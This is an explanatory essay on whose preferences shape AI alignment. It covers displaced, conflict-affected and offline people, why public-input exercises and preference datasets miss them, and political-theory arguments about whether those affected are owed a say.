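# Representing the values of people who cannot take part in AI development

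## Who is unable to take part in shaping AI, and what keeps them out?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system behave in line with human intentions and values. For the language models behind chatbots, much of that work depends on elicitation, which means asking people what they want or observing what they choose, and then training the model on the results. In this field, a preference is what someone picks or ranks higher in a given comparison. A value is a more stable commitment that a person would cite to explain or correct a preference.

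No method can consult all eight billion people, so every method misses some. Those missed often include people living amid armed conflict, people displaced by conflict or persecution, and people with little or no internet access. These conditions overlap, but they exclude people in different ways.

### Where human preferences enter a model

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it from the web. People who write a lot online, in languages with many web pages, therefore influence it more than people who write little. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey from Stanford University, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call these writers data subjects and point out that many of them do not know that their words are in the training set. Those writers influence the model without having chosen to, and people who have never posted anything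 do not have even that influence.

Next the developer pays people to compare answers. Suppose a user writes that her family has fled the fighting and asks whether they should go back to their village. The model produces two replies. Reply A is to wait until the authorities declare the area safe, and reply B is to ask relatives who have already returned. A rater picks A. A second model, the reward model, gives the replies scores a and b, and the usual formula converts these into a predicted chance that a rater picks A: 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). If A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance is 43 percent. Training adjusts the scores to fit the rater's choice better, and at 1.0 and 0.1 the chance is 71 percent. After thousands of such comparisons, the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

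A rater may prefer answers that recommend official advice because her own authorities have earned her trust. The data include her preference but not her reason, so the chatbot will lean slightly towards official advice for everybody, including people whose own authorities burned their village.

Developers also write down principles for how a model should behave, and some have a model, instead of a human rater, grade replies against them. The people who draft these principles, usually company staff, have a large say. Other people have a smaller say, through the thumbs-up button and the conversations that developers study, but only if they can use the product. Some developers and researchers also ask the public how models should behave, through surveys, interview studies or deliberations. These exercises matter most for the people Ziems and colleagues call indirect stakeholders, who are affected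 by a model they don't use, such as patients whose doctor uses one to write clinical notes. An interviewer can in principle ask such a person anything, but most exercises recruit people who are already online.

OpenAI was unusually open about whose preferences it used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company used a screening test to hire 40 contractors, who ranked replies to mostly English prompts, many of them written by OpenAI's customers. According to the paper, the resulting model reflected what one particular group wanted, mainly these contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, and not what people in general value. The team found that labellers who had produced none of the training data liked the model about as much, but left broader groups of users for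 later work. Any pool of raters is a specific group of people, and this section is about those who had no chance of joining it.

### The people who are missing

The most careful count covers displaced people. UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026), the UN refugee agency's yearly statistical report, puts the number of forcibly displaced people at 117.8 million at the end of 2025, or one in 70 people worldwide. Of these, 68.7 million were internally displaced people (IDPs), who have fled their homes without crossing a border. Another 41.6 million were refugees, including some groups with related forms of protection, and 9 million were asylum-seekers awaiting a decision. The total fell by 4 percent in 2025, the first fall in a decade, as large numbers went back to Afghanistan, Syria, Sudan and elsewhere, often to places that were still unsafe. Even this count is uncertain, since the IDP figure comes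 from the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre and UNHCR's own tally is 4.5 million lower.

Displacement often lasts for years, so developers who wait to survey refugees until they return home may wait for most of a generation. UNHCR classes 70 percent of the refugees under its mandate as living in protracted situations, meaning five years or more in exile with no solution in prospect. In Eastern and Southern Africa, the median time people spend as registered refugees or asylum-seekers is just under 16 years, and those who register before the age of five remain registered longest.

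Estimates for war zones are rougher. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counts 65 active conflicts in 35 countries in 2025, the most since 1946. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), from ACLED, an organisation that records violent events worldwide, estimates that 831 million people were exposed to conflict that year. ACLED also gives this as 16 percent of the global population, but 831 million is only about a tenth of some eight billion people. Exposure is also a loose measure of who is kept out, because it includes many people whose phones still work.

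People who are offline are the largest group unable to take part in shaping AI. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76 percent of the world, now use the internet and that 2 billion do not (ITU, 2026). The share of people online is 93 percent in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income ones.

War and disconnection are separate problems. Even if all of ACLED's 831 million people were offline, more than a billion other offline people would still live outside any conflict. Many of them live in rural areas, where 63 percent of people use the internet, compared with 82 percent in cities.

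By contrast, people in Ukraine can help to shape how others judge AI models, even during a war. *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) describes a test that three researchers at a university in Lviv built during the war to measure whether language models favour stereotypes about veterans and internally displaced people (IDPs). The paper reports that about 3.9 million Ukrainians were internally displaced in mid-2026 and about 5.7 million were refugees abroad. Four of the six models tested preferred stereotyped sentences in Ukrainian about at least one of the two groups, most strongly about IDPs, while the English results were mostly balanced. The researchers found no earlier test with stereotypes written specifically about IDPs. Two well-known English-language tests had taken their categories from US employment law, which has no category for IDPs.

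Displacement alone is a poor predictor of internet access. Germany, a rich country where nearly everybody is online, hosts about 2.7 million refugees. Chad, one of the poorest countries, hosts about 1.5 million, and most people there probably are not online.

### The barriers

About seven-eighths of the people who are offline live within reach of a mobile internet signal but do not use it. ITU estimates that 97 percent of the world's population is covered by at least a 3G signal, which leaves roughly 250 million people out of range. Price is one reason people with a signal stay offline. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1 percent of average national income per person, three times the usual affordability target of 2 percent. People in low-income countries who do subscribe to mobile broadband use 3.4 gigabytes a month per subscription, compared with 20 in high-income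 countries.

Not owning a phone also keeps people out. In low-income countries, 57 percent of people aged ten and over own one. Many of the rest borrow, which limits what they can take part in. A login code can arrive when someone else has the phone, and the owner can read whatever the borrower typed. If a survey accepts one response per number, a household that shares a phone can respond only once, more often than not through the person who controls the phone. Women are already less likely than men to be online, at 74 percent against 79 percent worldwide. Charging a phone is a daily expense for households without electricity, and in a war the power often fails for everyone at once.

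People with internet access may still be unable to read two long replies and say which is better. Speech software can help, but only if it handles their language. Small languages tend to be missing from the web text, the raters' instructions and the survey form. The International Rescue Committee (2026) shows that wider coverage is possible by running Signpost, an information service for displaced people, in more than 25 languages and nearly 30 countries. But giving people answers in their own language is different from asking them how the model behind those answers should behave.

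AI companies also decide which countries to serve. According to UNHCR, the five largest internally displaced populations are in Sudan, Colombia, Syria, Yemen and Afghanistan. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* lists only Colombia among these. The other four countries have 24.3 million internally displaced people, over a third of the world total. The list also omits the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia, South Sudan, Myanmar and Ethiopia, but includes Ukraine and Palestine. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* includes all of these countries except Syria, with "certain exceptions" for Ukraine. It also omits Iran and Venezuela.

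The detailed rules exclude some people who move between countries. Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* requires users of its chatbot to be physically in a supported place and to log in with a phone number from one. Someone who has fled from Sudan to Chad, a supported country, cannot log in with her Sudanese number. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, people can lose their accounts for using the service from an unsupported country, and paying with a method from one leads to a block.

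Regional restrictions have some justification. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites legal, regulatory and security risks, though it mainly concerns companies under Chinese control. Still, companies and governments could lift these restrictions more quickly than any other barrier. Deeb's *Google Gemini now directly accessible in Syria without VPN* (2026), carried by the Syrian state news agency in September, reported that people in Syria could now use Google's chatbot without software that disguises their location.

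A survey panel is a standing list of people who have agreed to answer questions, usually online and for pay. Companies build panels where clients want respondents and where payments go through. If no panel covers Darfur, a person there has no chance of being selected. Statisticians call the resulting distortion coverage error. Researchers often correct a lopsided sample by giving extra weight to the answers of under-represented groups, but this can't work for a group that has given no answers. Giving more weight to Sudanese people in London would only substitute their views for those of people in Darfur.

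Legal status makes several of these problems worse. A person without papers may be unable to register a SIM card, open a bank account or receive a panel's payment. Internally displaced people are mostly citizens, but UNHCR notes that they lack the formal protections refugees have. It counts 4.5 million stateless people, whom no country recognises as nationals, and believes the true number is much higher because so many are unregistered. Refugees are also often missing from official data, and UNHCR is still calling for investment so that national surveys count them systematically. If a researcher models a sample on a survey that misses refugees, the sample will miss them too. Problems with legal status can last for decades. UNHCR describes William, who fled Angola at seven and is now 60. His former refugee status still restricts his movement in Zambia and makes it hard for him to keep his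 business going.

Danger keeps interviewers away and gives people good reason not to talk. ACLED recorded more than 56,000 incidents of violence against civilians in 2025, the most in five years, and attributes 35 percent of such violence to state forces, up from 20 percent in 2020. Humanitarian Action's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* puts the number of civilians killed in conflict between January and mid-October 2025 at 56,000 or more. Frightened people tend to decline questions about how an AI model should handle topics such as religion or criticism of the government, or to answer with an eye to who may be listening. War also displaces people, which makes lists of respondents outdated. By the end of March 2026, about a month into the escalation in Iran, 3.2 million people there were temporarily displaced, so a sample of addresses from early February would have been badly out of date.

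Lack of time is the most ordinary obstacle. A deliberation may take a weekend, and rating work takes hours of steady attention. A mother who spends the morning queuing for water and the afternoon queuing for food has time for neither. Paying participants helps if the money can reach them, but it also brings in people who cannot afford to refuse.

### Refugees as data workers

Paid work on AI is a possible way for displaced people to take part in its development, but few of them have such work. *Human-led AI opens tech jobs for refugees* (2026), an article from the science news service SciDev.Net, describes two organisations, Na'amal and EqualReach, that find remote coding, IT and design work for refugees. The Bulgarian company Humans in the Loop has trained and paid refugees to label data. Na'amal's chief executive, Lorraine Charles, told SciDev.Net that training programmes have multiplied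 while skilled refugees remain largely shut out of paid work.

Labelling gives workers little say in the values applied, even though it may be decent work. Ziems and colleagues point out that people with power over annotators, such as a project manager or the client who ordered the data, often choose which values the labels express. For example, a client's guidelines might tell workers to mark a reply as harmful if it helps anyone cross a border without papers. A labeller who saved her children by crossing a border that way may think the rule badly wrong. If she labels by her own judgment, the quality check records an error, and she will lose the job after enough errors. If she follows the rule, the data will attribute the client's view to her, and a developer could truthfully report that refugees had helped to train the model.

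An annotator's judgment has some influence where the guidelines are vague, and Ziems and colleagues note that annotators' own standpoints affect what a model learns to value. But that influence lasts only until somebody tightens the guidelines. She would have a say only if her objections could change them.

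## Whose preferences do current exercises record, and whom do they miss?

A labeller has to apply the client's rules, whereas the organisers of a public-input exercise want people's own opinions on how AI models should behave. A displaced person could use such an exercise to tell a developer what she values, if she were able to take part.

Five exercises give a fair idea of whose preferences are recorded. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked chatbot replies, and the company compared their rankings with its own rules. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026) draws on interviews with people who use its chatbot, Claude. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* are regular online discussions, and the non-profit passes the results to AI companies and governments. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues,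 2025) describes Community Alignment, a large set of ratings that Meta released for others to train models on. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes an older dataset, collected in late 2023, of people's conversations with 21 language models and the scores they gave the replies.

| Organiser | Who could take part | People | Where | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
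| OpenAI | Recruits who read English | About 1,000 | 19 countries, about a third in the US | English, with reasons in any native language |
| Anthropic | Anyone with a Claude.ai account | 80,508 | 159 countries | 70 |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Members of an online panel | About 1,000 a round | About 55 to 65 countries a round | 7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Workers on a data-labelling platform | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 5 |
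| Kirk and colleagues | English-speaking members of an online panel | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | English |

As far as the organisers describe their methods, a person needed an internet connection to join any of the five.

### From rankings to rules

OpenAI's study has the clearest link between participants' answers and a model's behaviour. The company's published Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on which people could reasonably disagree, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking, but did not comment on the Spec itself. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies by applying the Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

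Where the gaps were largest, a researcher or a model drafted changes to the Spec, and company staff reviewed the drafts. OpenAI adopted some, put off others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. So about a thousand members of the public had limited influence on the written rules for one of the world's most widely used chatbots. The company chose the prompts and never asked participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. Their rankings also could not change the rules on subjects such as checkpoints or food aid if no prompt dealt with them.

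The participants were originally from more than 50 countries, including Syria, Lebanon and Ukraine, but the Syrians and Ukrainians lived elsewhere when they took part. A Syrian who reads English in Rotterdam can report her own views but may not be able to speak for people still in Idlib. OpenAI lists the English requirement as a source of selection bias.

### Asking everyone who has an account

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited every Claude.ai account holder to be interviewed by a version of Claude. It asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and which developments would go against what they value. Claude also sorted the answers into categories. The company says the results inform how it builds Claude, although the follow-up it describes is mostly further research.

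About 23,000 of the interviews came from North America, 15,000 from Western Europe, 2,000 from the Middle East, 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa and 1,000 from North Africa. The count for Central Asia rounds to zero. North America, with about 5 percent of the world's people, supplied nearly 30 percent of the interviews, while sub-Saharan Africa, with about 15 percent, supplied 2 or 3 percent. That is roughly forty times as many interviews per person in North America. People in countries that Anthropic does not serve, such as Sudan and Syria, were not invited because they had no permitted way to get an account.

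Of the interviewees in sub-Saharan Africa, 24 percent had a negative view of AI, compared with 36 percent in Western Europe. Africans may be keener on AI than Europeans, but the difference may also reflect who was interviewed. Anthropic points out that its users are probably early adopters who already like new technology. Somebody in Malawi who pays for data by the day and still uses Claude may be much more enthusiastic about AI than her neighbours.

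Of the five exercises, the interviews from Ukraine give the best evidence that war need not prevent people from taking part. A soldier credited "my AI friends" with bringing the soldier back to life at moments when dead people lay nearby. An entrepreneur kept awake by shelling had found that the best way to cope was "to immerse myself in learning something as deeply as I can". A software engineer had learned two programming languages with Claude's help and got a job at a company whose staff can defer mobilisation, which the engineer said had given them freedom of movement.

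Developers could learn from these answers. This entrepreneur wanted hard lessons, whereas someone guessing at the needs of a person under shelling might train a model to offer comfort. The method probably helped too, because an automated interviewer needs no safe road to the front, works in Ukrainian, and can wait until the power comes back, if it comes back within the week. Still, everyone who answered had a working device, an account and a reason to keep using the product. A villager whose nearest mast has been destroyed has none of these, and interviewing more connected Ukrainians will not record his preferences.

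### Filling quotas from a panel

Of the five organisers, the Collective Intelligence Project tries hardest to match the world's population. It finds participants through Prolific, a company that runs an online panel. Banks (2025), writing for Prolific in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, explains that each region gets places in proportion to its population, so if 8.5 percent of humanity lives in Southeast Asia, 8.5 percent of the sample comes from there. Prolific also balances the sample by sex and country where it has plenty of members, but where it has few, it opens the study to people from any country in the region, first come, first served.

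That last rule matters a great deal for people in war zones. If sub-Saharan Africa has 150 places, Kenyans and Nigerians could fill them all before anyone in South Sudan logs in, and the regional total would still be correct.

*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026), written from inside the Collective Intelligence Project, measures how far the samples fall short. The method divides the world's population into cells, such as Kenyan women in a particular age bracket. For each cell, it takes the difference between the cell's share of the sample and its share of the population, ignoring the sign. Half the sum of these differences is the fraction of the sample that would have to move to another cell for a perfect match. If two cells each hold half of the population but the sample splits 80 to 20, each difference is 0.3, so 30 percent of the sample would have to move.

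In the seven rounds of Global Dialogues, 1 percent of the sample was out of place by gender, 17 percent by continent, and 66 percent by country, gender and age together. Some of that 66 percent is unavoidable, because a thousand people cannot fill all 2,699 combinations, but an ideal sample of the same size would have only about 21 percent out of place.

Weighting can correct some of the imbalance, but it makes the estimate noisier. If one respondent has to count for twenty people, any chance influence on her answers, such as her mood that day, counts twenty times too. Hadfield measures this loss of precision with the effective sample size, the number of people in a well-balanced sample that would give equally precise results. On average, about 1,075 participants gave an effective sample size of 189. When the cells combined country with urban or rural residence, it was only 96, because so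 few villagers are on online panels. Even these figures are too high, because the calculation leaves out every cell that had no respondents. None of Hadfield's cells refers to displacement, so a sample with no displaced people could still get a perfect score.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025, calls the dialogues "the world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI. That may be true, since they score higher on Hadfield's index than even the World Values Survey, which interviews some 57,600 people a wave but in fewer countries. The World Values Survey, with an effective sample of 5,695, gives far more precise results for the places it covers. The review's claim of more than 10,000 participants in six dialogues is harder to accept, because the seven rounds in Hadfield's data add up to about 7,500. The review lists Meta, the AI company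 Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes among the users of the findings, so gaps in the sample could affect decisions well beyond one company.

### Who picks the model, and what is on the menu

Online panels are unrepresentative, so for PRISM Kirk and colleagues set up 33 separate studies for individual countries and matched two further samples to the British and American censuses. Even so, they report that their participants skew white, Western and educated, and all of them speak English.

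PRISM is still useful because the team used it to test what happens when some people choose a model for others. They drew groups of 100 from the American participants, used each group's ratings to find its favourite model, and measured how much other Americans liked that model. When only men chose, the population as a whole tended to get a model it liked less. More worryingly, when only white people chose, average satisfaction was at least as high as when a representative group chose, but non-white people were worse off. Developers would miss this harm if they looked only at the average.

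Regional differences were also large. One model gained seven places in the ranking when only participants from Africa counted, and another lost seven when only those from Asia did. Some of that is noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 people vary a lot. The experiment shows how an absent group can lose out, but it doesn't measure how much people in Darfur lose, because the people left out in this test were Americans whose ratings the team had.

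Two-thirds of the 233,319 comparisons in Meta's Community Alignment are in languages other than English. The annotators came from five countries, none of them in Africa or the Middle East. They earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

Zhang and colleagues also found a problem that better recruitment would not solve. Through the polling company YouGov, they showed 15,000 people in the same five countries a set of replies that expressed different values. One scale they used runs from self-expression values to survival values, which put economic and physical security first. People's choices spread widely across this scale in every country, but the English replies of 21 language models clustered at the self-expression end, and at the secular end of a second scale. The models' replies matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

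Developers usually produce the replies for raters by sampling from such models several times. Only 30 percent of sets of four replies produced this way contained even one that leaned towards survival values. Even if a displaced woman joined the raters, and preferred answers that put her children's safety ahead of personal fulfilment, most of the time she would see no such answer. She would pick the least bad of the four, and the data would record this as her preference. Zhang and colleagues found a simple partial remedy: asking one model for four replies that represent diverse values. That raised the figure from 30 to 53 percent, and Community Alignment uses replies of this kind.

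### How far off the results can be

Statisticians have a short formula for the size of a coverage error:

bias = share not covered × (mean of covered − mean of not covered)

Suppose a survey in a country at war asks whether chatbots should advise people on which road out of town is safe. The survey covers only the 70 percent of the population who are online. They can check the chatbot's advice against live reports, and 60 percent of them say yes. The other 30 percent would hear the advice second-hand, hours later, and only 20 percent of them would say yes. The organisers will report 60 percent support, but support across the whole population is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20, or 48 percent. The 12-point gap matches the formula, 0.3 × (60 − 20).

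A larger sample from the online population does not help, because it only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number, 60. The margin is about 3 points either side with 1,000 random respondents and about 0.3 points with 80,000.

Weighting may not help either. If half of the population lives in cities, where 90 percent are online, and half in the countryside, where 50 percent are, city people make up 64 percent of respondents. Researchers would give their answers less weight so that they count for half of the total.

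| | Online | Support among online people | Support among offline people | True support | Survey result after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 90% | 60% | 20% | 56% | 60% |
| Countryside | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Whole country | 70% | 60% | 20% | 48% | 60% |

The weighted sample has the right number of villagers, but the estimate has not changed. All the villagers who answered are online, so giving them more weight only makes them stand in for more people who disagree with them. Weighting by country, age or sex fails in the same way whenever connected and unconnected people in the same demographic group hold different views. Weighting works if connected and unconnected people differ only in things the researchers have measured, for instance if offline villagers think as online villagers do. The researchers cannot tell from the survey whether this is true, because nobody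 offline answered it.

Data from the United States suggest that the assumption can fail badly. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans through YouGov in late 2025 for its Public Record, the company's first study to include people who do not use AI. Among those who use AI at work every day, 54 percent worried about AI taking jobs, compared with 70 percent of those who never use it. A researcher who had reached only the heaviest users would give college graduates less weight, because they are more common in that group than among other Americans. But more educated Americans worry more about job losses, and if that also holds among heavy users, this correction would lower the estimate and move it further from the non-users' 70 percent. The Public Record itself covers only Americans who are online.

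The formula also applies to a published result. According to Banks, the first Global Dialogues found that about half of people use AI daily by choice. The ITU estimates that roughly 24 percent of the world's population is offline. Hardly any of these people can use a chatbot, so even if the participants were a perfect sample of everyone online, the worldwide figure would be nearer 38 percent. For low-income countries, where 68 percent are offline, the same calculation gives 16 percent.

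The participants come from a panel of people who do paid tasks on the internet, so they are not a perfect sample of everybody online. Such a panel leaves out almost all of humanity, so the bias is nearly the full difference between panel members and everyone else.

The published findings may still be right. People with and without internet access may agree on some questions, in which case leaving out those without access creates no bias, however many are missing. The five exercises provide no way to tell whether they do. The UN Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* at least had a chance of reaching people who have a phone but no internet, because it relied mainly on telephone interviews, with about 1,000 people in each country.

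### What models get wrong about displaced people and war zones

Two studies from 2026 found faults in how language models treat displaced people and armed conflicts, but neither shows that missing preference data caused the faults. To show this, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, one with ratings from displaced people and one without, and compare them.

The first is WarBias, the Ukrainian test of stereotypes about veterans and IDPs. Makovska and colleagues collected 120 stereotypes from research and monitoring reports, for example that IDPs damage rented flats, live off aid or tend to collaborate with occupying forces. A language model turned these into 1,007 sets of three sentences, which human annotators checked. Each set has one sentence that expresses the stereotype, one that counters it and one on an unrelated subject. The team compared the probability each model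 gave each sentence with the probability it gave the same sentence about people in general. A score of 50 percent means that a model leans towards the stereotype as often as against it.

In Ukrainian, Google's Gemma-3-12B scored 73.9 percent for IDPs and 65.3 percent for veterans. MamayLM-12B, a version of Gemma adapted for Ukrainian, did about as badly on IDPs, at 72.3 percent, while a larger MamayLM model showed no overall preference. Most English scores were close to balance, but Llama-3.1-8B's score for IDPs was 68.6 percent in English, which is towards the stereotypes, and 36.1 percent in Ukrainian, which is against them. Translation may explain part of the difference between the languages, because the English sentences were machine-translated and no human had yet reviewed them. All six models are small and can be downloaded by anyone, so we can infer little about the leading chatbots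 from their scores.

These stereotypes could come from web text as well as from raters. Makovska and colleagues cite research showing that local Ukrainian news sites often portrayed people displaced from Donbas as passive and dependent on aid. The team weakened the stereotypes without asking displaced people for their preferences, by training 48 adapted versions of the models on the team's own sentences. The preference for stereotypes fell in 46 of them, even on claims left out of the training. Most of the Ukrainian versions overcorrected and came to favour the opposite claims.

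The team did not specifically recruit internally displaced people (IDPs) or veterans as annotators for the test. Of the 34 annotators who filled in a questionnaire, ten said that they or someone close to them belonged to one of these groups, and most were between 18 and 24. Seven raters judged how harmful each stereotype would be if many people believed it. They rated the claim that others should decide where displaced people live as the most harmful. Displaced people might well agree with that rating, but the study does not show whether they do.

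The second study concerns knowledge. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) compared the amount of English-language news about 22 countries with the number of violent events and protests there. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, more than two hundred times as many. The study then asked two models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, to predict whether conflict deaths in a country would rise well above their recent level over 30 days, given only the country's name and the dates.

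For the seven countries with the least coverage, including Yemen, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Llama predicted a rise in deaths in all 210 cases, but deaths rose in only 53. For the four countries with the most coverage, GPT-4o never predicted a rise, although five occurred. A simple statistical formula that used recent death counts, but not the country they came from, did better overall than either model. In a further test, the models were also given the number of violent events in each of three earlier months, and their forecasts for the less-covered countries became worse.

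Nemkova suspects that thin news coverage gave the models a crude picture of some countries, but says that the study cannot establish the cause. There is reason to doubt this explanation, since a model given only "Yemen" and a date has little to go on except Yemen's reputation, and a constant answer is then not very surprising. The results for individual countries also fit the theory poorly. Llama predicted a rise every month for Ukraine and for Israel, the country with the most coverage. GPT-4o always predicted a rise in Myanmar and rarely detected one in Somalia, although the English-language press neglects both countries. Both models are now old, and Nemkova allows that newer ones trained to reason at length may do better.

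## Why would people who never use an AI system be owed a say in it?

Suppose a landlord in Poltava asks a chatbot whether to let his flat to a family from Donbas. The WarBias test included the stereotype that internally displaced people damage rented flats. If the chatbot's answer reflects that stereotype, the family may lose the flat and never learn that a chatbot was involved. The landlord can press the thumbs-down button or switch to another product, but the family, who have more to lose, can't object to an answer they never saw.

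A better-trained model might give the landlord a better answer. Whether the family should also have a say in how the model behaves is a separate question, and political theorists were debating more general versions of it long before chatbots existed.

### Everyone affected, or everyone ruled?

The all-affected principle is the view that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024), which introduces a volume of essays for and against the view, traces it to the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl revived the principle in 1970. He thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he immediately listed problems with it. For example, a friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections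 because the results mattered so much to them.

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them, a conclusion Dahl had found troubling. Whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, so nobody can list the affected people before the vote. The safe course is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which in a connected world would give each person a vote on a great many decisions.

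Critics take this as a refutation. Many prefer the all-subjected principle, under which only the people who must obey a rule need a say in making it. For a chatbot, that would mean its users at most. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider an assistant that refuses to buy meat for its owner because of rules someone else chose. They argue that this coerces the owner only if he cannot easily use another assistant or buy the meat himself. If several models with different values were always available, much of the problem would disappear.

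Even with competing chatbots to choose from, the family from Donbas would still be owed a say, because their landlord makes the choice. The all-subjected principle better supports a say for a refugee whose asylum claim a border agency assesses with a language model, because she has to live with the decision and cannot take her claim to a competitor.

The narrower principle also includes more people than its supporters expect. Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, points out that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism. If being subject to a law earns a vote on it, many foreigners should have one. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties in even the best version of the principle and suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle. That seems right, since having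 to obey a rule is one way of being affected by it.

### A say in proportion to the stake

Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, would give people a say only in decisions that affect their chances to develop their abilities and govern their own lives. Those chances depend on things like food, shelter, schooling and security, and the greater the effect on them, the stronger the claim to a say. This is his reply to the objection that nearly everyone would have a say in nearly everything, which he thinks follows only if every effect, however slight, earns an equal vote. A say can also take forms other than a vote, such as a right to speak at a hearing, to bring a legal claim or to have an organisation argue one's case.

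*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) shows how weighting votes in proportion to people's stakes can give each person what matters most to them. Three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who wants it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, every proposal loses by two to one, so everyone loses the vote that matters most to them. If the person with the most at stake in each proposal has 6 votes and the others have 2 each, every proposal passes by 6 to 4.

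Rich people have a stake in more things, so an investor with shares in fifty companies that use AI might claim more votes than a family in a tent. Angell and Huseby answer that having more money at stake does not make an interest stronger, and that a little more control over one's life matters most to those who have hardly any. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would avoid this by adjusting votes for how well off people are. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. A displaced woman could then use most of hers on the few AI decisions that affect her, provided she heard about them in time.

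Other critics doubt that a vote is what vulnerable people need. In the volume that Fung and Gray edited, Anna Stilz argues that votes are an unreliable way to protect important interests, because a minority may be outvoted and people in a very large electorate may lack the information to vote well. Joseph Carens, writing about immigration, thinks that what is decided matters more than who takes part. Hayward (2024), in *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle*, describes a related view that outsiders have a right to have their interests considered but no right to take part. On that view, an AI company could do its duty to the family from Donbas by studying what they need, without giving them any power.

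### Two reasons to ask people

One reason to ask people who never use an AI system what they think, rather than only study them, is that they know things about their own lives that outsiders miss. Fung and Gray retell a case from a chapter by Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich, in which the Gates Foundation spent some $100 million on HIV/AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but over the same period infant mortality grew and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some critics think that higher pay in AIDS work drew doctors and nurses away from primary care. If they are right, the foundation might have learned of this risk from a few conversations with midwives.

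The other reason is that adults are entitled to a part in decisions about their own lives, and deciding what is good for them without their input treats them as less than equals, even if the decision turns out well. Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that the foundation would have owed the people of Botswana some influence even if every grant had made them healthier.

Learning people's views and respecting their standing are separate reasons to consult them. If a machine could perfectly predict how every displaced person would answer any question, a developer who respected their standing would still have to ask them, even though it would no longer need to for information, just as a country with perfect opinion polls would still have to hold elections.

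Most existing efforts only give developers information about people's views. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) reviewed several projects that gathered preferences from wider groups, including PRISM, and found them all consultative, meaning that participants gave their views but had no power over the final model. In one, about 1,000 Americans helped to draft principles for Anthropic's models. The public's list overlapped little with the company's own, and according to Peter and Devlin, Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles in its later models. OpenAI's ranking exercise led to changes in its rules, but company staff decided which changes to make. Telephone surveys, paid ratings and interviews in refugee camps would be no different if the developer remained free to ignore the results. To respect people's standing, a company has to give up some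 of that freedom. It could bind itself to the result of a vote, let people appeal against a decision, or let a body that represents them block a feature.

Companies in other industries rarely give a say to people who don't use their products, and Stilz points out that a corporation can be legitimate without being democratic. But people in a working democracy can influence companies through their government. A Canadian who dislikes how AI companies behave can press her parliament to regulate them, while a Sudanese refugee in Chad has no parliament that answers to her. Fung and Gray similarly argue that a charity can tell its beneficiaries to use the political process only if they have one.

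Developers also have a practical reason to care about who is owed a say. The 2026 article *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* notes that social media platforms became better at serving their users while the public increasingly questioned why a handful of firms should control what people see and say online.

### Three choices that developers cannot avoid

A developer who accepts some version of this argument still has to turn many people's views into the behaviour of one model. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) divides this task into three choices: whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Baum argues that designers must make all three before they start. A model cannot settle whose views count by learning from people, because someone must first choose which people it learns from. Similarly, American women first got the vote from an electorate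 of men.

Deciding whose views count is especially hard in a war. Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and thinks that leaving children out may do little harm as long as their parents count. But that doesn't help children who lost their parents while fleeing. He also asks whether to include violent and antisocial people. A survey of a conflict zone will reach some of the men who burned villages as well as the people who fled, and someone would have to judge guilt while the fighting continues in order to exclude those men.

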